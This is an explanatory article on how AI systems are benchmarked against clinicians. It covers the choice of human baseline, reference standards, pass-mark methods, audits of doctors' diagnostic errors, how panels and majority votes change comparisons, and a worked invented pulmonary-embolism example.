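# Choosing human baselines and auditing errors when AI is evaluated against human experts

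## What is compared when an AI system is tested against experts

When an AI system is compared with human experts, both attempt the same tasks and someone scores the answers. Companies cite such tests when they announce a product. Researchers use them to follow progress, and evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, use them to judge whether a model could help somebody cause severe harm. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace the present practice in medicine to a 1959 paper in *Science*, in which Ledley and Lusted argued for testing diagnostic computers on difficult clinical cases.

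The public usually sees the results in a very short form, such as the headline *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). *UB AI tool outperformed other AI tools* (Goldbaum, 2025), on a university news page, reported that a program had also beaten "most doctors" on the American licensing exam. Readers can't tell from either headline which doctors took part, what they could look up, or who decided the right answers. Those details can reverse a result, as an invented case shows.

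### One hundred patient records

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a language model (a program that writes answers to written questions after being trained on a great deal of text) recognises a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Hospital staff take 100 records of emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The model and five emergency doctors review all 100 and answer yes or no to whether each patient has a clot. The numbers in this example are made up.

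The staff first choose the records, 20 of which come from patients who had a clot, so that the test includes clots to find. If they pick only textbook clots, everyone will score well and the hospital will learn little about its ordinary, ambiguous patients. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, suggest taking consecutive cases for this reason. They also warn against leaving later events in the record. If a model is being tested on detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the record should not show that somebody had already given antibiotics. In the clot test, the record should not show that the patient had started blood thinners.

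A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI system. The five doctors make 5, 6, 8, 11 and 15 errors, or 9 on average, and the model makes 14. The model does worse than the average doctor and far worse than the best, but slightly better than the worst, so a company could truthfully announce that its model had outperformed a practising emergency physician. "Comparator" is the wider term for whatever the AI system is compared with, which might be one clinician, a panel, a clinician using the AI, usual care or no care at all.

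The right baseline group depends on what the tester wants to know. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with general human ability, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the framework's purpose but would not help a hospital that is testing an AI system on finding blood clots. Readers also need to know who was in the group. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, developers who give a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test.

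Such differences are hard to avoid. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same instructions, response format and access to tools on both sides. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute between researchers who want identical conditions and others who want conditions adapted to how people and models work. The clot test shows why the dispute persists. A written record is the model's normal input, but an emergency doctor can normally see the patient and ask another question, so identical conditions deprive only the doctors of information they would usually have. Comparison is also difficult because the model can give different answers to the same record on different runs. McKinney and colleagues list repeated runs as one remedy.

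The hospital then needs a reference standard, the method used to settle who is right. Here it is a CT scan of the vessels in the lungs or, for patients who were not scanned, three months of follow-up without a clot. In *STARD 2015*, a widely used checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) define the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They reserve "gold standard" for a method free of error, which a CT scan is not, because a radiologist can overlook a small clot. They also ask researchers to report whether the people applying the reference standard knew the result of the test under study. A radiologist who has already seen the model's "yes" may look harder at the scan.

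Applying the reference standard to each record yields the answer key, the list of answers that the test counts as correct: 20 yes, 80 no. The key inherits the radiologist's mistakes and may add clerical ones. Scoring against it gives these results:

| | Model | Average doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Clots found, of 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Clots missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms, among 80 patients without a clot | 12 | 4 |
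| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Error rate | 14% | 9% |

The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the doctor or model flags (18 of 20 for the model). Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the doctor or model clears (68 of 80 for the model). The doctors make fewer errors overall, but the model misses fewer clots.

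Whether the model or the average doctor does better depends on how much worse a missed clot is than a false alarm. If one miss counts as much as *w* false alarms, the model's weighted error total is 2*w* + 12 and the average doctor's is 5*w* + 4. The totals are equal when *w* = 8/3, or about 2.7. Anyone who thinks a missed clot is at least three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the model on this test, despite its higher error rate.

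Another weakness of the error rate is that it depends on how common the condition is. McKinney and colleagues describe a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" would be 95% accurate but miss every case. Suppose only 5 of the hospital's 100 patients had a clot, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The model would make about 15 errors and the average doctor 6, while a program that always answered "no" would make 5. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that neither is a fixed property of a test, because both vary with how patients present and what tests they have already had.

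An error audit is a systematic check of a sample of answers or decisions to find errors and judge their seriousness. Suppose senior doctors recheck the model's 14 errors and find that three of its "false alarms" were real clots missing from the radiologist's answer key. The hospital corrects the model's error rate to 11%. But nobody rechecks the errors charged to the doctors, some of which may also be due to mistakes in the key, and nobody applies the corrected key to the doctors' answers on those three records. This is one-sided re-checking, which means reviewing disputed answers for only one party to a comparison. It also misses every record on which the model agreed with a wrong key. An auditor who drew a random sample from all 100 records, without knowing who had given which answer, might also catch those errors.

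### Test score, job performance and patient benefit

The table supports the claim that, on these records, the model found more clots than the average doctor and raised more false alarms. People often take this test result as a claim about job performance (that the model would do the doctor's work better) or patient benefit (that using the model would improve patients' health), but the table lacks the evidence needed for either.

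Answering yes or no about a finished record is only part of an emergency doctor's job. By the time an AI model receives the record, somebody has already talked to the patient, decided what to write down and ordered the first tests. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model 79 real cases from a Boston emergency department and found its lists of possible diagnoses as good as or better than those of two attending physicians. They conceded that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next than on diagnostic accuracy. The word "superhuman" in their title therefore fits the diagnostic task much better than it fits the job as a whole.

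Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without answer choices. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. Doctors do not get answer choices when they see patients, so the lower figure is probably closer to how the models would perform in a clinic. The study's human-expert scores come from the multiple-choice format, and doctors might also score lower without the choices, so the results do not show that doctors would outperform the models on open-ended questions. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how even real doctors actually perform.

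To measure patient benefit, the hospital would instead have to compare patients whose doctors see the model's answer with patients who receive usual care. Finding three more clots per 100 patients helps only if the doctors believe the warnings and the treatment works for those patients. The eight extra false alarms also lead to scans, radiation and hours of waiting. McKinney and colleagues describe randomised trials as the way to measure such effects, but note that outcomes researchers can clearly attribute to the AI tend to matter less to patients, while many other factors influence the outcomes that matter most, such as deaths.

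*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19, about 0.4%, were prospective randomised trials. Models outperformed people in 33% of the 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, and the outcome depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. Many of those models are now old, so the 33% is a poor guide to current systems, but the finding that results depend on the task and the people is more likely to hold.

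### From exam questions to patient records

Tests from before 2025 are out of date, but they show how the methods developed. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, found nine studies that met their criteria, all about medical images. In one, 145 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals judged 100 images of skin lesions. Biopsies had confirmed the melanomas, but experts had classed the other moles as benign by consensus, so the test used two reference standards of quite different strength.

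Exam questions became the usual test once language models arrived, partly for convenience. Raji calls medical exams the lowest-hanging fruit because researchers can compile and run them so easily. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that the best score on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, the start-up OpenEvidence reports a perfect score on the exam, up from 90% two years earlier.

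Researchers responded with harder material. Brodeur and colleagues moved in one paper from 143 published case reports to 20 virtual patients, whose details arrived in stages, and then to the emergency records. Other groups built simulated consultations, in which the model has to gather the information itself. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual real cases, classifies medical tests by whether their answers come from an examination key or from what happened to the patient. The second kind of answer is usually harder to obtain but does not depend on an examiner's opinion.

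The choice of baseline also matters more when AI systems score well. Brodeur and colleagues observe that most earlier studies had no physician baseline, and that this was justifiable while the programs performed poorly. A program that fails the exam loses to almost any group of doctors, but whether a strong program wins can depend entirely on which group the researchers pick. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 83.8% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which is far above the passing score of 50% but below the human-expert score of 90%. On MedQA the same models beat the expert score of 87% by 7.7 points, but the expert score comes from earlier work and has no confidence interval, so the size of the lead is less certain than it looks.

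Errors in the answer key also matter more when scores are high. A model that scores 94.7% on the 1,273 MedQA questions has 68 answers marked wrong. If the key were wrong on 25 questions (a hypothetical figure), those mistakes could account for more than a third of the 68, but only about one in twenty of the 2022 model's roughly 507 errors.

### Equal limits and equal auditing

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to use the model, and knows that its own doctors err on 9% of such records. One question of fairness is whether to apply an equal error limit, which allows AI and human professionals to err equally often, or to cause equal expected harm, on the same task. The model fails on frequency, with 14 errors to the doctors' 9, but passes on expected harm if a missed clot is at least three times as bad as a false alarm. There are also arguments for a stricter limit on AI, and for a looser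 one where the alternative is no doctor at all.

Equal auditing requires auditors to use the same procedure to search for and judge errors by AI and by human professionals. This is separate from the error limit set for each side, so a hospital could set a stricter limit for the model and still audit both sides equally. Setting the same limit but auditing the two sides differently is harder to defend. If reviewers excuse three of the model's errors after a second look but never recheck the doctors' answers, the hospital is comparing a corrected error count with an uncorrected one, and it cannot tell whether either side has met the limit.

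## How clinicians are examined and their errors audited

A hospital cannot hold an AI system to the same error limit as its doctors until someone finds out how often doctors err. Licensing exams do not measure this, and audits of doctors' work measure it only in some areas, with results that depend heavily on where the auditors look and what they count as an error.

### Setting a pass mark

Many medical exams use the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, to set their pass mark. A panel of judges, usually doctors who teach or supervise, imagines a candidate who is only just competent enough to pass. For every question, each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question, and the sum of those averages is the pass mark.

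If the averages for a five-question test are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the pass mark is their sum, 3.5 out of 5 (70%), so a candidate needs four correct answers. The fourth question adds only 0.5 to the pass mark because the judges expect the barely competent candidate to miss it half the time.

If the judges' estimates are right and the answers are independent of one another, the barely competent candidate passes, with at least four right answers, about 52% of the time. A longer test hardly changes that figure but makes it harder for weaker candidates to pass by luck. Luck typically moves a score by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation) on five questions like these, and by about 3 points on 200 questions with the same mix of difficulty.

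A panel of 15 GPs, some of them trainees, went through this exercise in 2018 for an English selection test, according to Health Education England's *How has the minimum standard required been calculated?* The organisers expected doctors who scored below the pass mark to need a very high level of support, and perhaps to drop out or never become safe to practise. They set no quota, so every candidate could pass.

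A different panel setting the pass mark might have imagined a different candidate. UK medical schools have traditionally set their own final exams and pass marks. In *Variation in performance on common content items at UK medical schools*, Hope, Kluth and colleagues compared schools on a shared pool of questions, partly to see whether candidates would pass under different standard-setting methods.

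McLachlan (2019), in *An Independent Review of the Prescribing Safety Assessment*, considers whether the pass mark should be 100% for a UK exam on prescribing drugs safely. A 100% pass mark would fail very good candidates, because someone with a 99% chance of getting each question right would still get at least one wrong on a 60-question paper about 45% of the time.

### Exams with patient actors

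The UK Medical Licensing Assessment, which students have had to pass since the 2024–25 academic year, has two parts because a written paper cannot show whether a doctor can get the full story from a frightened patient. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts as a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge and an assessment of clinical and professional skills, in which candidates respond to situations from medical practice. The General Medical Council (GMC), the UK regulator, checks whether each school's exams meet its requirements. For example, the GMC's *Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA) Applied knowledge test (AKT)* (2024) records that Norwich Medical School's written test complied.

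Schools usually run the skills part of the exam as a circuit of timed "stations". At one station, an actor might play a man with chest pain who mentions his father's early death only if the candidate asks about his family. An examiner watches, marks a checklist of things the candidate should ask or do, and gives a separate overall grade.

These examiners see real candidates, so nobody has to imagine one. In a common method called borderline regression, the organisers plot each candidate's checklist score against the examiner's overall grade and fit a straight line. Suppose a station has 20 checklist points, the grades are 0 for a fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a pass and 3 for good, and the fitted line is

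score = 8 + 3 × grade.

The line predicts a score of 11 for a borderline candidate, so 11 becomes the pass mark for that station. The pass marks for all stations add up to the pass mark for the exam. The result still depends on the examiners, because if they graded more of the same performances "borderline", the line would shift and change the pass mark.

The US medical licensing exam (USMLE) had a comparable part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, until its organisers dropped it in 2021. The USMLE scores that AI companies report therefore come from tests without real patients or actors playing them.

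Specialists also disagree about these pass marks. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* reports a complaint about the simulated consultations that British trainees must pass to qualify as GPs. Psychometricians (specialists in measuring ability) argue that a statistical mistake has set the mark too low, letting about 150 extra candidates qualify each year. Even if they are right, that figure doesn't measure how many more mistakes those doctors make with patients.

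### Where auditors look for errors

Once doctors are in practice, their errors come to light in several ways, and each way has its own blind spot.

| Method | What is sampled | Who judges | Does the judge know the outcome? | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mammography audit | All positive mammograms, plus cancers the centre later hears about | A doctor at the same centre | Yes | Missed cancers that nobody reports back |
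| Peer review of radiology reports | A selection of scans that colleagues have already read | Another radiologist | Sometimes, from later scans | Anything both radiologists overlook |
| Chart review with triggers | Records with a suspicious pattern, ideally plus a control group | Trained doctors | Usually | Errors that left no trace in the record |
| Autopsy | Some of the patients who died | A pathologist | Yes | Errors in everyone who survived |
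| Malpractice claims | Cases in which somebody claimed compensation | Insurers, lawyers and expert witnesses | Yes | The large majority of errors, which never lead to a claim |

Mammography has the most formal audit system. US federal regulations (eCFR) require every centre to follow up its positive mammograms, compare them with the pathology results and analyse the figures at least every 12 months, for each doctor and for the centre as a whole. The analysis must include three numbers. The recall rate is the percentage of screening mammograms after which the doctor asks for more images. The positive predictive value is the percentage of patients with a positive mammogram who are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

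None of the three shows how many cancers a doctor missed. Two radiologists might each detect 5 cancers per 1,000 women, even though one had 6 to find and the other had 8. When the centre learns that a former patient has cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms, but it may never hear about a woman who moved away and was diagnosed elsewhere.

The regulations also set no targets for the three numbers. Inspectors visit every year and check that each centre has a system for recording its audit data, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), and a centre that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its certificate. When the FDA (2023) updated the rules, one of its stated aims was to strengthen the audit so that doctors get better feedback on their readings.

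In 2010 Patricia Carney and colleagues published an Angoff exercise in which ten expert radiologists pictured 100 doctors who read screening mammograms and decided what performance was minimally acceptable. The experts set minimums of 75% for sensitivity and 2.5 cancers detected per 1,000 readings, and acceptable ranges of 88% to 95% for specificity and 5% to 12% for recall rate. Carney's group estimated that 18% to 28% of practising doctors would fall short on sensitivity or cancer detection, and that more would miss the ranges for specificity and recall. These criteria are about as close as medicine comes to an explicit error limit. They are forgiving, since a radiologist can miss a quarter of cancers and still meet the sensitivity minimum, and one who misses more is advised to consider further training.

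In other kinds of imaging, auditors mostly rely on second readings. In a common American scheme, a radiologist comparing a new scan with an old one also grades the colleague who read the old one. Second readers find an important missed abnormality in roughly 2% to 5% of routine examinations. The error rate is higher in research collections, between 10% and 50%, mainly because most of their scans are abnormal.

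Language models have begun to do some of this checking. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarises a Chinese study by Shen, Wu and colleagues that compared five models with 12 radiologists at finding errors in emergency radiology reports. One model, DeepSeek-R1, did well enough that the digest suggests it as a proofreading aid. However, checking only the report cannot reveal a tumour that the radiologist never mentioned.

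Reading patient records at random is slow because most contain no error. Auditors therefore use triggers, which are automatic searches for patterns that often follow a mistake. The best-known hospital instrument, the Global Trigger Tool, mainly finds errors of commission, such as giving the wrong drug. Missed diagnoses are mostly errors of omission, in which somebody failed to do something they should have done, and these are harder to spot. One US government study of 785 hospitalised Medicare patients used five detection methods and found serious adverse events in 13% of the patients, but classified none of these events as diagnostic errors.

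*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) draws on a study that used triggers aimed at diagnosis. The study searched the records of two large US health systems for primary care visits that led to an unplanned hospital admission or an unscheduled return visit within 14 days. Doctors then reviewed samples of the records for missed opportunities, cases in which the evidence for the right diagnosis was already available. They found errors in 20.9% of the visits before an admission, 5.4% of the visits before a return and 2.1% of the remaining visits. More recently, Marks, Gibney and colleagues had language models screen emergency records that triggers had flagged. According to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025), the models were accurate at ruling cases out, which left human reviewers with less to read.

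Autopsy is the most reliable way to establish what was wrong with a patient. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* compared doctors' diagnoses with post-mortem findings for 881 infants and young children and found discrepancies, most of them major, in 39.5% of cases. That figure cannot be applied to sick children in general, because the sample excludes children who were correctly diagnosed and saved.

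Autopsies have also become rare. *Agreement between clinical and anatomopathological diagnoses in pediatric intensive care* cites a recommendation that teaching hospitals perform them after at least 25% of deaths, and reports that many manage 10% or less. Wang, a forensic pathologist whose 2026 commentary UCSF CODEX summarises, sees this as a problem for medical AI because an algorithm trained on doctors' unverified diagnoses can learn the doctors' mistakes along with their skill.

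Diagnostic error is the most common reason for malpractice claims in the US. These claims are easy to collect and useful for studying how serious mistakes happen. But they cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because few errors lead to a claim, some claims involve no error, and nobody knows how many correct diagnoses were made.

### How often clinicians are wrong

The best-known US estimate is that about 1 in 20 adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. It comes from Singh and colleagues, who scaled up the three percentages from their trigger searches:

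| Visits | Errors found in the records reviewed | All visits of this kind | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by an unplanned admission | 141 of 674 | 1,086 | 227 |
| Followed by an unscheduled return | 36 of 669 | 14,777 | 795 |
| No trigger | 13 of 614 | 193,810 | 4,104 |

The total is 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, or 6.29%. Only about 80.5% of US adults see an outpatient doctor in a given year, which brings the figure down to 5.06% of all adults. Adding missed colorectal and lung cancers, estimated from two other studies, raises it to 5.08%.

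Four-fifths of the total is therefore based on 13 errors in 614 records. The 95% confidence interval for 13 in 614 runs from about 1.2% to 3.6%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a national figure between 3.4% and 7.9%. The rate also depends on the denominator, since dividing the same 5,126 errors by visits instead of patients gives 2.4%. Singh and colleagues believe they undercounted, because records leave things out and their triggers were poor at catching uncommon or slowly developing diseases.

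Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, sampled consultations at random from 21 general practices in England instead of using triggers to select them. Two GPs read each record independently and discussed every case either of them had flagged. They agreed on a missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%. For 40 of the 89, both reviewers rated the missed opportunity only as "possible". About half of the consultations involved no new diagnosis. The rate would be about 8% if it included only consultations in which the lead reviewer saw a new diagnosis or a missed one.

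Before the discussions, the two reviewers had often disagreed. At least one of them flagged an error in 207 consultations, but both did so in only 35. Counting every case flagged by either GP gives an error rate of 10.0%, while counting only those that both flagged independently gives 1.7%. Agreement on errors did not improve with practice and was lower in the second half of the study than in the first. If a hospital counted only errors flagged by both reviewers when auditing its doctors, but errors flagged by either when auditing an AI system, the AI system's error rate would look about six times as high even if its work were identical.

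Estimates are higher for hospital patients, who are sicker. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two experienced internists reviewed randomly ordered admissions at five Swiss hospitals. They found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients (15%) and judged that the error had harmed 43 of the 52. Here too, the reviewers had independently agreed on only 18 errors, and meetings with senior colleagues settled the disputed cases.

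One of their cases involves the same disease as the invented clot test. Doctors paused a patient's blood thinner before a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain and a lower oxygen level. The doctors suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on a chest X-ray and decided to wait. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. The reviewers classified this as a delayed diagnosis with major harm. They were probably right, but they knew the outcome when they read the record. The decision to wait might have looked more reasonable to someone who had only the information the doctors had when they made it.

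Some of the most alarming diagnostic error rates come from studies of patients who had already fared badly. Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) describes a review of nearly 2,500 patients at 29 academic medical centres who had died or moved to intensive care. About 23% had experienced a diagnostic error, and 18% had been harmed by one. Schnipper, one of the researchers, warned in a Brigham and Women's Hospital press release that the study "does not tell us the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in the hospital". HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports on a later study that aimed to cover all general medical patients and estimated that about 1 in 14 experience a harmful error.

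A changed diagnosis is easier to count than an error. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, followed 515 patients from a Swiss emergency department to a hospital ward. For 52 of them (10.1%), the emergency diagnosis was wrong, missed or delayed compared with the discharge diagnosis. The researchers call these differences discrepancies rather than errors because a diagnosis can change without anyone having made a mistake, and the discharge diagnosis can itself be wrong. Five doctors supplied about half of the cases, so the sample was also uneven.

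Later writers often drop that distinction. A US government report suggested that emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the report extrapolated from four small studies, none of them American. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, adds that the report's overall error rate of 5.7% combines results from the Canary Islands and Berne, and that the Berne researchers had explicitly said they were counting discrepancies, not errors. It also objects to the use of malpractice claims to estimate how errors are distributed among diseases. These objections are sound, although emergency doctors have an interest in a lower figure.

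### The 10 to 15 percent figure

Many papers state that doctors get 10% to 15% of diagnoses wrong. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* gives the range as fact. NEJM Clinician attributes it to autopsy data from recent decades. Singh and colleagues instead cite a 1995 book chapter by Arthur Elstein, a psychologist who studied how doctors think, and present his estimate as an example of expert opinion. If that is the source, the figure began as an experienced researcher's judgement about diagnosis in general rather than a count of errors in a defined group of patients.

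Later studies seem to confirm Elstein's range. When researchers sent people with textbook symptoms of common diseases into clinics unannounced, doctors got 13% to 15% of the diagnoses wrong. Autopsies find major discrepancies in 10% to 20% of cases, and the two Swiss studies found rates of 10.1% and 15%. But these are percentages of different things: visits where there was always a disease to diagnose, deaths selected for autopsy, emergency admissions, and entire hospital stays. Their similarity is therefore partly a coincidence. Elstein may have been right about the rough size of the problem, but his range is not a suitable human baseline for an AI system on a particular task.

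A well-known estimate is that diagnostic errors cause 40,000 to 80,000 US deaths a year. *Factors and impact of physicians’ diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* attributes this figure to a study, but Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, describe the same range as a "back-of-the-napkin estimate".

### What a pass means for a doctor and for a model

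A doctor who scored 70% on a licensing exam will not necessarily misdiagnose 30% of patients. Examiners choose questions that separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the mix of cases is quite unlike that in an ordinary clinic. A licence certifies that its holder once met a minimum standard, and the profession also relies on supervision. New UK graduates receive only provisional registration and work under supervision for a year. In Ackfeld and colleagues' study, the participating doctors were on average under 28, and the residents discussed every case with a senior physician, so the 10.1% reflects the performance of a supervised team. Complaints, disciplinary hearings and lawsuits come later and deal with individual failures.

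When a model passes the same exam as a medical graduate, the result supports fewer conclusions. A graduate's score is informative partly because of the experience that normally comes with it. A graduate who knows the right treatment for a clot has usually also spent years on wards, examined patients under supervision and learned to tell when somebody looks ill. The exam does not test most of this, and a model can do well without any of it.

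Sun and colleagues imagine a practice that receives a job application from a "Dr. Alex Ivy" with excellent licensing results, and ask how it should judge the applicant's competence. They argue that a total score doesn't show what kinds of errors a model makes or how well it will do on tasks outside the test. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. As an example, they cite a study in which GPT-4 passed the Japanese licensing exam. The same study found that language models sometimes chose options that doctors must strictly avoid. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a total score could hide the same fault in a newer model.

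The pass mark also means less for a model, because Angoff judges estimate what a barely competent person would know. In the five-question example, suppose a model answers the four harder questions correctly but misses the easy one, which the judges rated at 0.9. It passes with four out of five, though by the judges' estimates a barely competent doctor would produce that pattern less than 2% of the time. If a doctor did this once, examiners would probably treat the miss as a slip. In a model, it might indicate a gap that hardly any doctor has, but the exam would give both the same score.

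Failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that cannot pass under fair conditions probably lacks knowledge that every new doctor needs. A hospital can reject it without further study. For models that pass, Sun and colleagues recommend testing the underlying abilities separately, and they warn that categories developed for people may not fit AI systems. One of their examples is AMIE, a medical conversation system from Google. Its evaluators drew partly on the criteria of the UK skills assessment and had patient actors and specialists rate its consultations. This makes the test more like the second half of a doctor's exam, but still not like the supervised year that follows.

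## Which people serve as the comparison

"Better than a doctor" can mean better than a new graduate or better than the head of a department. Which one to use as the comparison depends on what the evaluators want to find out.

| Comparator | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| Member of the public | Would a person with no medical training do better by asking the AI system? |
| Trainee | Could it do work that hospitals now give to supervised juniors? |
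| Average practitioner | Would a typical patient get a more accurate answer from it than from a typical doctor? |
| Specialist in the field | Is it accurate enough to replace a referral? |
| Best expert | Can it do something that no person can? |
| Panel | Does it do better than a team that discusses the case? |
| Clinician using AI | Does a doctor's involvement improve the AI system's answers or make them worse? |

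A specialist sets a high standard only within the specialty. A cardiologist, for example, would probably find fewer clots on a lung scan than a third-year radiology trainee. Usual care can also involve more than one person. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so an AI system that outperforms one radiologist may still do worse than the screening service.

### A sample of adults or a sample of experts

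*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes an especially broad human baseline, a representative sample of adults. The Google DeepMind researchers behind it would test AI systems on ten general abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and report what percentage of the sample each system outperforms. They want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability, but they set a minimum level of education because many real tasks require knowledge and skills that people develop through schooling.

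The US has about one million practising doctors among more than 260 million adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about four doctors. An AI system could outperform 990 of the 1,000 people at diagnosis and still do worse than all four doctors. An expert baseline, however, tests only the experts' specialty, and a model that finds more clots than radiologists do may still remember conversations poorly or plan badly. The DeepMind researchers write that anyone deploying a system for a particular job must also test it on that job, and they don't offer their tests as a substitute for expert comparisons.

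Reporting the percentage of people a model outperformed would suit expert baselines too. In the invented clot test, the model outperformed one of the five doctors. "Better than 20% of the doctors" describes this result more fully than "worse than average" or "better than a practising emergency physician", although all three are true.

### The average, the best and the majority

In the same test, a second model with 7 errors would beat the average doctor (9 errors) and the median doctor (8) but lose to the best two (5 and 6). The hospital's choice of baseline would determine whether the model had reached "expert level".

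Researchers can also combine several people's answers, which changes the human score even though each person's skill stays the same. Suppose three doctors each have a 50% chance of naming a patient's disease, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so at least one is right 87.5% of the time. But when their diagnoses conflict, the patient benefits only if somebody can tell which one is right. The 87.5% is therefore a fair baseline for how often at least one doctor names the disease, but it overstates how often the three would treat the patient for it.

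Scoring lists of possible diagnoses has a similar effect, because one doctor gets several attempts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates recent comparisons between AI systems and doctors. In one of them, by Tu and colleagues at Google, 20 primary care doctors held text consultations with patient actors. The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 66% of consultations and among their top three in 76%. The AI system's scores were 78% and 90%. Comparing the AI system's top-three score with the doctors' first-choice score would give it a lead of 24 percentage points, twice its 12-point lead on first choices.

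A majority vote needs no one to recognise the right answer. If three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, again independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Voting lowers accuracy when each doctor is right less than half the time. If three doctors are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time.

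Doctors' errors are correlated, because they learned from similar textbooks and the same symptom can mislead them all. If every doctor misdiagnoses the same one case in five, and each is right on 87.5% of the other cases, each is right 70% of the time overall.

| | One doctor | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| One case in five fools everyone | 70% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

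The shared errors barely affect the vote, but they remove most of the gain from counting a case as correct when any of the doctors gets it right. A researcher who calculates a best-of-three baseline from individual scores, without checking who was wrong on which case, can greatly overestimate what three doctors would achieve.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. Comparing a single doctor's answer with the combined answer from several runs of a model gives the model an advantage. Microsoft's best-known medical result involves this kind of comparison.

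### Microsoft's simulated panel

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described this as more than four times the rate of "a group of experienced physicians". *Science* published a paper on the system in October 2026, and the multiple was smaller, at more than twice the accuracy of general physicians according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

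*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint behind the first announcement, describes a test that turns 304 difficult published cases into interactive exercises. A doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the whole case supplies the findings. When the participant commits to a diagnosis, another language model marks it against the published one.

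MAI-DxO makes a single language model play five doctors who debate each case. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, for example, while another argues against the leading diagnosis. The highest score, 85.5%, came from running several of these panels and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. A single panel with no spending limit scored 81.9%. OpenAI's o3, the underlying model, scored 78.6% alone, so most of the lead over the doctors came from o3 rather than the simulated teamwork.

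The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone, and Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source, mainly because the answers are published online. The doctors were given only the 56 most recent cases. Each attempted 36 of them on average and spent about 12 minutes on a case. They averaged 19.9% accuracy.

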